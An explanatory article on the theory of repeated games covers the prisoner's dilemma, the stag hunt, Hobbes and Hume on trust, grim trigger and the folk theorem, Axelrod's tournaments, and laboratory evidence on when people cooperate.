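# Cooperation, Crime and Prosperity: What the Theory of Repeated Games Explains

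## Why people fail to cooperate when all would gain

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One branch, the theory of repeated games, deals with people who meet more than once and can respond to how they treated each other before. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use it to explain why mostly self-interested people often keep their word, leave each other's property alone and pay for what they share, and why at other times they do none of this. The explanation starts with people who meet only once, because they have the strongest reasons not to cooperate.

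Suppose a grain merchant and a cloth merchant in different towns agree to swap a cartload of each. Each wants the other's goods more than their own, so an honest swap would leave both better off. But they will never deal again, no court covers both towns, and each has to send a cart before the other's arrives. If the cloth is coming, the grain merchant can get it for nothing by sending a covered cart of chaff. If it isn't, sending chaff at least saves the grain. The cloth merchant can reason the same way about sending rags. If both act on this reasoning, they keep their own goods and miss the gains from the swap.

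The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a smaller version. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each would prefer the other's colour, and both would like two caps best of all. Each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, so they don't swap. The entry concludes that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome this problem or avoid it.

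### The prisoner's dilemma

Both stories are cases of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, a research institute that was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker named the game and made up a story to explain it to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they face only a minor firearms charge. Cooperating here means cooperating with the other prisoner by staying silent.

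In the table below, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's, and higher is better.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets you more either way, and the other player is in the same position. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

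A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, so this is not an equilibrium either. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and in this game both would be better off with mutual cooperation.

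The argument does not require a player to guess what the other will do, or even to know the other's payoffs. It also does not require the players to be selfish. If the payoffs measure how well each outcome serves a player's aims, two merchants who are both trading to raise money for orphanages will still fail to cooperate, and both orphanages will receive less than they could have. In theory, talking beforehand does not help either, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs.

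### Two numbers in place of four

For most purposes, two numbers can replace the four payoffs. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the table and dividing by 2 turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, so that mutual cooperation scores 1 and mutual defection scores 0. The temptation, g, is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. The loss, ℓ, is how much worse a cheated cooperator does than under mutual defection, which here is 0.5. Cheating an honest partner therefore doubles your profit on the deal, while being cheated loses you half of what an honest deal would have earned. In any prisoner's dilemma, g is the gap between the top two payoffs divided by the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and ℓ is the gap between the bottom two payoffs divided by the same amount.

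The conversion, like the one from Fahrenheit to Celsius, moves the zero and changes the size of the unit. It leaves the choices in the game unchanged because they depend on differences between payoffs, which all shrink in the same proportion. There is some evidence that real people see it that way too. The economists Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used this scale to pool laboratory experiments from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and payoffs that ranged from 0.09 to 2.57 for g and from 0.11 to 8 for ℓ. They found that the amounts they had added and multiplied by in the conversion had no significant effect in predicting who cooperated in the games they examined. One of the experiments, which Kagel and Schley published in 2013, used the merchants' values of g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, and its participants cooperated no more and no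 less when the payoffs were written in cents instead of dollars.

The same data give a rough test of the prediction that everyone defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated behaviour in a game with g and ℓ both at 0.5 and only about a one-in-ten chance of a second round, which is close to a single meeting. About 49% of people cooperate in the opening round of the first such game they play, but only about 20% do so by the fifteenth. The theory therefore describes beginners badly and experienced players a good deal better.

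The last quantity the theory needs is the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. A gain of 1 in the next round counts as δ now, and a gain of 1 in the round after that counts as δ × δ. A gain of 1 in every round forever adds up to 1/(1 − δ), which is 4 when δ is 0.75. The discount factor depends on both patience and the chance of meeting again. A merchant who values next year's money at nine tenths of this year's, and who puts the chance that the partner will still be in business at five in six, has a δ of 0.9 × 5/6, or 0.75. In the laboratory it is simpler to work with chance alone. A random draw after each round decides whether there will be another, and with δ at 0.75 a pair can expect to play four rounds. The merchants who will never meet again have a δ of zero. When δ is high enough, two players who can see each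 other's past actions may be able to sustain honest dealing, a result that game theorists call the folk theorem.

### The stag hunt

Not every failure to cooperate is a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau described hunters who need every man at his post to catch a stag, but any one of them will leave to chase a passing hare. Game theorists have turned the passage into a game for two. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter, but they can catch it only together. A hare is worth 3, and either hunter can catch one alone. A hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0.

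Subtracting 3 from each of these payoffs puts the game on the same scale as the dilemma. The table gives your payoff in each game, treating hunting stag as cooperation and hunting hare as defection.

| | Dilemma: other cooperates | Dilemma: other defects | Stag hunt: other cooperates | Stag hunt: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −3 |
| **You defect** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

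The two games differ in the sign of g, the gain from deserting a cooperative partner. It is 1 in the dilemma and −1 in the stag hunt, so a stag hunter who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to leave. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, because a hunter who waits for the stag alone loses 3. A game like this, with several equilibria and a best choice that depends on what you expect others to do, is a coordination game.

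If the other hunter hunts stag with probability p, then in the original numbers hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so the required confidence is three quarters. Hunting hare is the risk-dominant choice, meaning the better one if you think the other player is equally likely to do either, because hunting stag is then worth only 2. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) concludes in *The Stag Hunt* that rational players can still arrive at the stag, but that they need a measure of trust to do it. In the prisoner's dilemma no amount of confidence is enough, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still earns 2 by cheating and only 1 by cooperating.

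The remedy depends on which of these problems people face. Two hunters who have settled for hares would both rather hunt the stag, and they will if each is confident that the other will too. Letting one commit first also works, because the first hunter can foresee that the second will gladly follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second mover cheats even if the first has cooperated, and someone who is confident that their partner will cooperate still gains by cheating. Solving the dilemma therefore requires changing the payoffs, while in the stag hunt changing expectations can be enough.

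Small changes of circumstance can move people from one game to the other. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes two men in a rowing boat with dinner waiting across the lake. When they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, each would row even if the other sat idle, and both get home faster if both row, so cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone goes in circles, which makes the game a stag hunt. If they return to their first seats but no dinner is waiting, each may prefer to sit still whatever the other does, which is the dilemma again. Repetition can also change the game, by turning a dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

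### Theft, broken promises and unpaid dues

A broken promise fits the prisoner's dilemma closely, since each side would like to receive the other's part of the bargain without delivering its own. Members of a group face the same temptation when their dues fund a shared benefit, or public good, because each may be better off not paying whatever the rest do. Theft fits the dilemma when two neighbours could each raid the other's barn. It fits less well when a robber meets a victim, because the robber chooses whether to steal, while the victim chooses whether to carry money, buy a lock or stay at home.

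The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dilemma remains even when only one of the two people would want to cheat a cooperator, provided the other knows it. An honest buyer who expects a seller to cheat stays away, and both lose the sale. But both sides must stand to gain from honest dealing. A mugger who would never otherwise have dealt with the victim gives up nothing by attacking, so the two are not in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, though a town full of potential muggers may be.

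### Hobbes and Hume

Thomas Hobbes described this problem in *Leviathan* (1651), long before game theory. He asked what life would be like with no power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. Anyone who planted, sowed or built could expect others to join forces and take the product. There would be "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain", and so no farming, shipping or large buildings. Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived like this. As evidence, he pointed to civil wars and to the reader who locks his chests at home even though laws and armed officers protect him.

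Modern writers often treat Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. The political theorist Michael Taylor does so in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, but he admits that the story is more complicated, and Hobbes's text supports him. Some of Hobbes's people attack for gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Others would be content with what they have and strike first only because they fear the rest. Their situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which a hunter goes after a hare because he doubts that the others will help him catch the stag. Hobbes's second law of nature also fits the stag hunt, since it asks a man to give up his right to everything only "when others are so too". In both cases the remedy is a sovereign whom everyone fears.

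David Hume gave a smaller-scale example in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. We would both profit if I helped you now and you helped me then, but once your harvest is in, you have nothing more to gain from me. I expect you not to help, so I don't help you, and we both lose our harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". A buyer who has paid for a car and is still waiting for the title is in the same position as the farmer who helps first. Hume thought it hopeless to cure people of selfishness, but he saw that they could cooperate for the sake of future gains. I can do you a service without any kindness, because I expect one back and another after that, and whoever makes a promise accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" for breaking it. This penalty deters only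 people who give the future some weight, and Hume knew that many give it too little. He blamed most injustice on the habit of preferring a trivial advantage now to a large one later, in other words, on a low δ.

Group size also matters. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common because each knows the project will be abandoned if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people cannot, he argued, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Skyrms interprets the example as a stag hunt, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes it as an early statement of free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. The stag hunt better describes the two neighbours, while free-riding better describes the larger group. Hume's solution for large groups was government, which builds bridges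 and opens harbours.

Hume also saw how dishonesty spreads. If others cheat, their example gives me a new reason to cheat, since by staying honest I would be the "cully", or dupe, of my own integrity. Eventually commerce becomes "very dangerous and uncertain". This suggests that making it in people's interest to cooperate both reduces crime and increases wealth, though neither Hobbes nor Hume said so explicitly.

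## When two people who meet again can afford to cooperate

Suppose the grain merchant and the cloth merchant now trade every year. There is still no court, each still has to send a cart before the other's arrives, and cheating an honest partner still doubles the profit on a deal, so g is 1. But each merchant can now base this year's delivery on what arrived last year.

### The threshold

The harshest way to do this is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the first defection and defecting ever after. Say that you sell the grain and the cloth merchant follows grim trigger. If you always send good grain, you earn 1 a year, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. If you send chaff this year, you earn 1 + g. From next year on you receive only rags, and the best you can do is to send chaff in return, which earns 0. Cheating is therefore worth 1 + g in total, and honesty pays when

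1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The merchants' threshold for δ is 0.5. At the δ of 0.75 calculated earlier, honest dealing is worth 4 and cheating is worth 2. If a war cuts the chance that a partner will still be in business from five in six to one in two, δ falls to 0.45, and the merchants have reason to cheat even though they are trading the same goods.

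Putting off the cheating doesn't help, because the comparison is the same every year. The threat is credible because once someone has cheated, each merchant expects the other to cheat forever, and the best reply to that is to cheat too. No other threat works better, since a merchant who always cheats can never earn less than 0. So below the threshold, no threat can keep both merchants honest every year.

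When δ reflects only the chance of another meeting, the average number of meetings is 1/(1 − δ), and cooperation requires that the partners expect to meet at least 1 + g times. The merchants need two meetings on average. The strongest temptation in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled was a g of 2.57, for which partners need between three and four meetings on average and δ must be at least 0.72. The loss from being cheated, ℓ, does not appear in the formula because someone who is certain that their partner follows grim trigger has no fear of being cheated, but ℓ matters a good deal to someone who is unsure.

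### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can also support much less attractive arrangements. Suppose the cloth merchant always sends good cloth, while you send good grain in odd years and chaff in even ones. If either of you departs from this custom, you both cheat forever after. You average 1.5 a year and the cloth merchant averages 0.25. The merchant has good reason to resent this, but if δ is at least 0.85, the merchant still does better by putting up with it than by ending the trade.

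The folk theorem covers all such arrangements. Roughly, if two people are patient enough and each can see what the other did, they can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each better off than the worst the other could do to them. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

An exact statement needs two definitions. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing the outcomes of the game over time. For example, (1.5, 0.25) is feasible because it is the average of (1, 1) and (2, −0.5), but no mixture gives both players 2, so (2, 2) is not feasible. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0.

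The theorem is that if a feasible pair of payoffs gives each player more than the minimax payoff, then for every δ close enough to 1, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which the players earn exactly that pair on average per round. The proof extends the reasoning behind grim trigger. Both players follow the arrangement until one departs from it, and then the other holds that player down to the minimax payoff forever. Departing brings a one-time gain, while the value of what the cheat loses grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

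This version leaves open whether the others would carry out the punishment, which might hurt them too. To deal with this problem, the economist James Friedman in 1971 had the players punish a cheat by returning to a Nash equilibrium of the single game, as the merchants do. The threat is credible because no player gains by abandoning an equilibrium alone. But this threat can support only outcomes that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. This is not a limitation in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection already holds both players to their minimax payoff of 0. In some other games, the minimax payoff is lower than the equilibrium payoff. Two rival firms, for example, may be able to flood a market and push each other's profits below what ordinary competition would leave them.

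Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed how to make the harsher threats credible. With two players, if either departs from the arrangement, both hold down each other's payoffs for a fixed number of rounds and then return to it. If either tries to escape the punishment early, it starts again. With three or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to hold down everyone else's payoffs at once, so the players who carry out a punishment have to be rewarded afterwards. This works only if payoffs can vary enough to reward those players without also rewarding the cheat.

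The theorem establishes what is possible but predicts very little. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium however patient the players are, because there is nothing to gain from being honest with someone who always cheats. The lopsided custom is an equilibrium too, and so are countless others. Greater patience adds equilibria without removing the bad ones. We can tell from g and δ when steady cooperation is out of reach, but above the threshold we can't tell from them whether a pair will cooperate, cheat or do something in between.

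### A last meeting that both can see coming

So far the merchants have never known which deal would be their last. Suppose instead that both know they will trade for exactly ten years. In the tenth year there is no future trade to lose, so both cheat, whatever has happened before. In the ninth, both know the other will cheat in the tenth anyway, so honesty earns them nothing later, and they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the first, and it would also apply if they knew they would trade for exactly fifty years.

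People don't behave like this, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledged. Experiments and everyday experience both suggest that cooperation is common in long games with a fixed end. The economist David Kreps and three colleagues offered an explanation in 1982. Each player may think there is a small chance that the other doesn't calculate and simply returns honesty for honesty. A calculating player then has a reason to pretend to be that kind of person until near the end. But Fudenberg and Maskin showed that this explanation is as permissive as the folk theorem, because a theorist who chooses the right kind of irrationality, however improbable, can support any outcome that the endless game allows.

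A more practical remedy is to give the players something to lose in the last round. In *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026), each player pays a sum to a neutral intermediary after each round and gets the money back when the game ends, except that the first to cheat forfeits theirs. Suppose the merchants will make three yearly deals, and each year counts for three quarters of the one before. After each of the first two deals, each merchant deposits half of an honest year's profit. A merchant who cheats in the third year gains one honest year's profit but forfeits the same amount in deposits, so cheating no longer pays. In the first two years, a merchant who cheats and withholds that year's deposit loses exactly as much in trade and refund as they gain. If the merchants are slightly more patient and the deposits slightly larger, honesty is strictly better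 in all three years.

A deposit smaller than the temptation to cheat in the last round cannot work, however patient the players are. In most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas that Salizzoni and colleagues examined, two or three rounds were enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Deposits do not help players whose patience is below the threshold g/(1 + g), no matter how many rounds they play. The scheme also depends on an intermediary who can see who cheated and who pays out as promised, which is much of what the merchants lacked when they had no court.

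Another answer changes the assumption about how people choose. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, Seven (2026) supposes that a player has to follow grim trigger with the same probability in every round, and so cannot be honest for nine years and plan to cheat in the tenth. Anyone who becomes more likely to cheat at the end also becomes more likely to cheat at the start, when there is most to lose. Both players can then keep to grim trigger even when they know which round is the last, provided there are at least 1 + 2g rounds, which is three for the merchants. The assumption may fit people who deal honestly out of habit, but it doesn't fit a merchant who plans around the date of the last cart.

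### Axelrod's tournaments

Grim trigger is easy to analyse but a risky way to treat a business partner, and theory alone does not show which strategy a sensible person should use. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find out by experiment. He recalled in *Citation Classic Commentary* that he became interested in the prisoner's dilemma because of the danger of nuclear war, and that computer chess contests gave him the idea of a tournament (Axelrod, 1992).

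Fourteen scholars who had studied the dilemma sent in computer programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program called RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a pair that always cooperated scored 600 points each and a pair that always defected scored 200 each. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, was the simplest. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. It won with an average of 504 points per game.

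Friedman entered grim trigger, which came seventh with a score of 473. Grim trigger and tit for tat both cooperated until the other side defected, so their scores differed because of what they did afterwards. The scores are from the table reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015).

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat's score | Grim trigger's score |
|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp's program | 597 | 307 |
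| Downing's program | 597 | 207 |
| RANDOM | 441 | 598 |
| Average over all 15 opponents | 504 | 473 |

Graaskamp's and Downing's programs sometimes defected first. Against tit-for-tat, they returned to cooperation and both sides did well. Against grim trigger, a single defection ruined the rest of the match. Forgiving RANDOM gained nothing, because its moves did not depend on its opponent's.

Knowing when the match would end also affected play. Two programs scored 600 against tit-for-tat's 595, exactly the result of cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. For the second tournament, Axelrod kept the length of the matches secret. He received 62 entries from people who had seen the first results, and tit-for-tat won again.

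From this, Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* advises players not to envy the other player's score, not to defect first, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever. Axelrod had expected it to be better to be slow to anger, and was surprised by how much it helped to respond to a defection at once. Tit-for-tat can never score more than its opponent in a match, but it won overall because its opponents did well too.

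Later work supports part of this advice but suggests that tit-for-tat itself mattered less. Rapoport and colleagues divided the first tournament's 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these contests. The most frequent winner, with 30%, was one of the two programs that defected in the last two rounds. Axelrod had classed eight programs as "nice" because they were not the first to defect, though he evidently overlooked defections at the very end. These eight won nearly all the contests, so being nice mattered more than playing tit-for-tat.

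The result of the second tournament has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original entries running again and played the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. But the field suited tit-for-tat, because many entrants had designed their programs with it in mind and the programs cooperated in 75% of moves. Knight and colleagues also held a tournament of 272 programs, most of them newer. Computer-trained programs, which took advantage of weak opponents, filled most of the top places. Borufsen's was the best of the old entries, in 16th place.

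### When a move goes wrong

In Axelrod's tournaments every program carried out its moves correctly and saw the other's moves exactly, but real merchants' goods can be lost or damaged on the way. Suppose you and the cloth merchant both play tit-for-tat, and one year rain spoils your grain on the road. The cloth merchant takes it for cheating and sends rags the next year, while you send good grain. The year after that, you answer the rags with chaff, and the cloth merchant goes back to good cloth. You keep taking turns cheating, each retaliating for the other's last offence, and average 0.75 a year instead of 1.

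Only another accident can break this pattern, and it is as likely to lead to lasting mutual cheating as to restore cooperation. Over the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its years in full cooperation, half in alternating revenge and a quarter in mutual cheating. Rarer accidents make each phase last longer but don't change these proportions. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similar result in a model of evolving populations, where any rate of error removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation under all fixed rules that respond only to the partner's last move. Under grim trigger, the first accident ends cooperation for good.

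Knight and colleagues tested this by reversing 1% of moves at random in the second tournament. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost first place. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating revenge. The comparison is a little unfair to the other entrants, who might have allowed for mistakes if they had known to expect them.

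One way to stop a feud is to overlook some offences. Generous tit-for-tat returns cooperation for cooperation but forgives a defection with probability q. If q is too high, cheating becomes worthwhile, and the payoffs determine the limit. If you cheat once, you gain 1 this year. Next year, with probability 1 − q, you send good grain and get rags, which leaves you with −0.5 instead of 1, a loss of 1.5. For very patient partners, cheating once is not worthwhile when (1 − q) × 1.5 is at least 1, so q can be at most one third. At that level, each act of revenge has a one-in-three chance of not happening, and most feuds end within a few years.

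Another successor is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if the other player cooperated and changes it otherwise. After an accidental defection, both sides defect for one round and then return to cooperation. But the strategy also punishes a deliberate cheat for only one round. Among the merchants, a cheat gains 1 now and loses one year's honest profit a year later. That loss is worth δ now, which is always less than 1. Two years of mutual cheating would be enough to deter cheating if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. This is only moderately above the 0.5 that grim trigger needs, and the partners can cooperate again afterwards.

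Forgiveness is harder to get right when nobody can be sure that anyone cheated. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, compare the problem to financial auditing and anti-doping tests, where one odd result proves little but a series may prove a lot. In their model, players track each other's records and punish only when a statistical test finds enough evidence of cheating. If the players are patient enough, this can sustain the same range of outcomes as the folk theorem. Players who test continuously can cap the chance of ever punishing an innocent partner, but the guarantee against cheating covers only people who cheat at a steady rate. Testing in separate blocks of rounds can also deter cheats who vary their timing, but the cap on false punishment is lost.

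The most serious challenge to Axelrod's advice about envy came in 2012, when William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies. As Dimou and McAvoy (2025) explain in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, these let one player fix a relation between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. For example, an extortionate player can ensure that it earns three times as much as its partner. The partner still does best by cooperating, but most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. When two such extortioners meet, however, both earn 0, because that is the only way each can earn three times as much as the other. When Knight and colleagues added strategies of this family to the second tournament, a generous one came first and the rest were scattered through the ranking. Outdoing a partner can therefore work against one accommodating person, but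 it is a poor general policy.

### Four things that make cooperation easier

A better chance of meeting again raises δ, which makes it easier to reach the threshold for cooperation. Axelrod's example is the Western Front in the First World War, where the same small units faced each other for long periods. Soldiers often left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could easily shell theirs. They did this against orders and without any fondness for the other side. Diamond dealers, who trade millions of dollars' worth of stones on a handshake, also know that they will deal with each other again.

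Cooperation is also easier when people gain less by cheating. If a quick look under the cover at the town gate catches enough chaff to halve your gain from cheating, g falls from 1 to 0.5 and the threshold falls from one half to one third.

Early detection matters as much. If you hide the chaff at the bottom of the cart and the cloth merchant takes k years to find it, you can cheat for k years before the punishment starts, and the condition for honesty becomes δᵏ ≥ g/(1 + g). With δ at 0.75, δᵏ is 0.75 if the cloth merchant notices within a year, 0.56 after two years and 0.42 after three. The merchants' threshold, g/(1 + g), is 0.5, so a fraud that stays hidden for three years is profitable. Axelrod made the same point about arms control, arguing that an agreement can last only if each side can detect violations before they add up to a decisive advantage.

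Finally, cooperation is easier to sustain when mutual defection has a lower payoff. In the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is the gain from cheating, 5 − 3, divided by the difference between the payoffs from cheating and mutual defection, 5 − 1. If the merchants could each sell their goods at home for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from one half to two thirds, because a broken partnership would hurt them less. If selling at home brought only 0.5, it would fall to 0.44. A merchant who can cheat one partner and find another the next year loses little, unless the new partner has heard about the cheating.

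## Why possible cooperation is often not reached

The threshold g/(1 + g) applies to a merchant who is certain that the other follows grim trigger, but a merchant sending a first cart to a new partner can't be certain of that.

### How repetition turns the dilemma into a stag hunt

Suppose each merchant picks one of two plans for the whole partnership, grim trigger or cheating every year. As before, g is 1, ℓ is 0.5 and δ is 0.75. If your partner follows grim trigger, you earn 4 in total by following it too and 2 by cheating. If you follow grim trigger and your partner cheats every year, you lose 0.5 in the first year, and from then on you both cheat and earn nothing. The table gives your total payoff.

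| | Other follows grim trigger | Other always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You follow grim trigger** | 4 | −0.5 |
| **You always cheat** | 2 | 0 |

In a single deal, a merchant does better by cheating whatever the other merchant does. Over a long partnership, cheating is better only if the other merchant cheats too. Both merchants prefer honest trade and neither wants to leave it once they are there, but either would lose by trying it alone. This kind of game is called a stag hunt. Skyrms concluded that the prospect of future dealings turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt rather than solving it.

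The merchants are still in a worse position than Rousseau's hunters in one respect, because a merchant who plans to cheat has a reason to pretend to be honest. He earns 2 if his partner is honest and 0 if his partner also cheats, whereas a hunter who goes after a hare gets the same hare whatever the other hunter does.

Honesty is worth trying if you think there is at least a one-in-five chance that your partner is honest too. If the cloth merchant follows grim trigger with probability p, following it yourself is worth 4p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, and cheating is worth 2p. The two are equal when p is 0.2.

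Suppose trouble on the roads lowers δ to 0.55. Honest trade remains an equilibrium, because δ is still above the threshold of 0.5. But a lasting partnership is now worth 1/(1 − 0.55), or 2.22, barely more than the 2 from cheating at once. The required confidence rises to 69%, so a merchant who puts the odds that the partner is honest at two to one still does better by cheating.

The general rule compares what you lose by trusting a cheat with what you gain by trusting an honest partner:

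required confidence = ℓ / (ℓ + 1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g)).

For the merchants it is 100% at a δ of 0.5, 50% at 0.6 and 6% at 0.9. The halfway point is the one at which grim trigger becomes risk dominant, and setting the formula to one half gives

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

When δ reflects only the chance of another meeting, this means the partners must meet 1 + g + ℓ times on average, rather than the 1 + g times under the earlier threshold. The merchants need an average of two and a half meetings instead of two.

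The loss from being cheated therefore matters a great deal, although it did not affect the first threshold. Suppose receiving a cart of rags would cost you 8 instead of 0.5, because you borrowed to buy the grain. With δ at 0.75, honest trade is still an equilibrium, but the confidence you need rises from 20% to 80%. Two poor traders may stay out of a bargain that two rich ones would readily try.

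### What people do in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled experiments that cover 32 treatments, or combinations of g, ℓ and δ, and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a participant played one partner until a random draw ended the game, then started again with another partner on the same terms. In a few treatments δ was zero, so partners played only one round. First-round choices are the easiest to compare, since later ones depend on how the partner has behaved. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated in the first round.

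| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium** | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| **Cooperation can be an equilibrium** | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| **Cooperation is also risk dominant** | 54 | 56 | 63 |

The last column rests on fewer people, because only 1,030 of the 2,415 participants played as many as fifteen games.

As the theory predicts, most people who try cooperating where it cannot be an equilibrium soon give it up (first row). Where cooperation can be an equilibrium, about half of people still don't cooperate (second row), so it is risky to assume, as economists often do when they study price-fixing, that people will cooperate whenever they can.

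The second row also includes the games in the third, so it doesn't show what happens when cooperation is possible but not risk dominant. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) separates the three cases in a larger collection of 161 sessions with 2,612 people, excluding single meetings. Over all rounds, people cooperated 10.5% of the time when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 18.6% when it could be an equilibrium but was not risk dominant, and 53.6% when it was both an equilibrium and risk dominant. People in the middle group therefore behaved much as they did when cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

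Cooperation isn't guaranteed even when it is risk dominant. In one treatment with δ at 0.875 and both g and ℓ at one third, 86% of people opened the seventh game by cooperating. In another with the same δ but g at 0.5 and ℓ at 3.5, only about a third did. Cooperation was risk dominant in both, but the required confidence was 5% in the first and 35% in the second.

The pattern is clearest within a single experiment. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 New York University undergraduates each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Cheating a cooperator always earned 50 points, mutual defection 25 and being cheated 12. The payoff from mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48 points) and the chance of another round varied between sessions. The last column of the table gives the share of players who always defected, which researchers later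 estimated from the students' choices.

| Chance of another round | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Required confidence | Always defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 100% | 91% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 66% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 76% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 49% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 11% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 0% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in every row except the first, and risk dominant in the last three. Yet in the fourth row, half the players had settled on never cooperating, even though an even chance of a decent partner was more than enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Cooperation became normal only when the required confidence was low. The merchants' required confidence is also low, at 20%, but the equation that Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted to the pooled data predicts a first-round cooperation rate of only about 64% in the merchants' game by the fifteenth attempt.

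These relationships also predict new results. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) reports a new two-player game, run at the University of Pittsburgh, in which the required confidence was one third. The pooled data implied that 50.0% of experienced players would cooperate in the first round, and 50.3% did.

### What experience teaches

People who are new to these games pay little attention to the future. In the game with g and ℓ both at 0.5, first-round cooperation fell to about 20% with experience when another round was very unlikely, but the pooled estimates show it rising from 62% to 81% when δ is about 0.9. The gap between the two cases is only 13 points in the first game but grows to 61 by the fifteenth.

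Participants learn more about each other than about the arithmetic of the game. When researchers asked participants how long a game with an even chance of continuing would last, 71% gave exactly the right average. Someone whose last partner opened by cooperating is 12 percentage points more likely to open that way with the next one, who is usually a different person. Having just played a game of 15 rounds instead of five also raises that likelihood by about six points.

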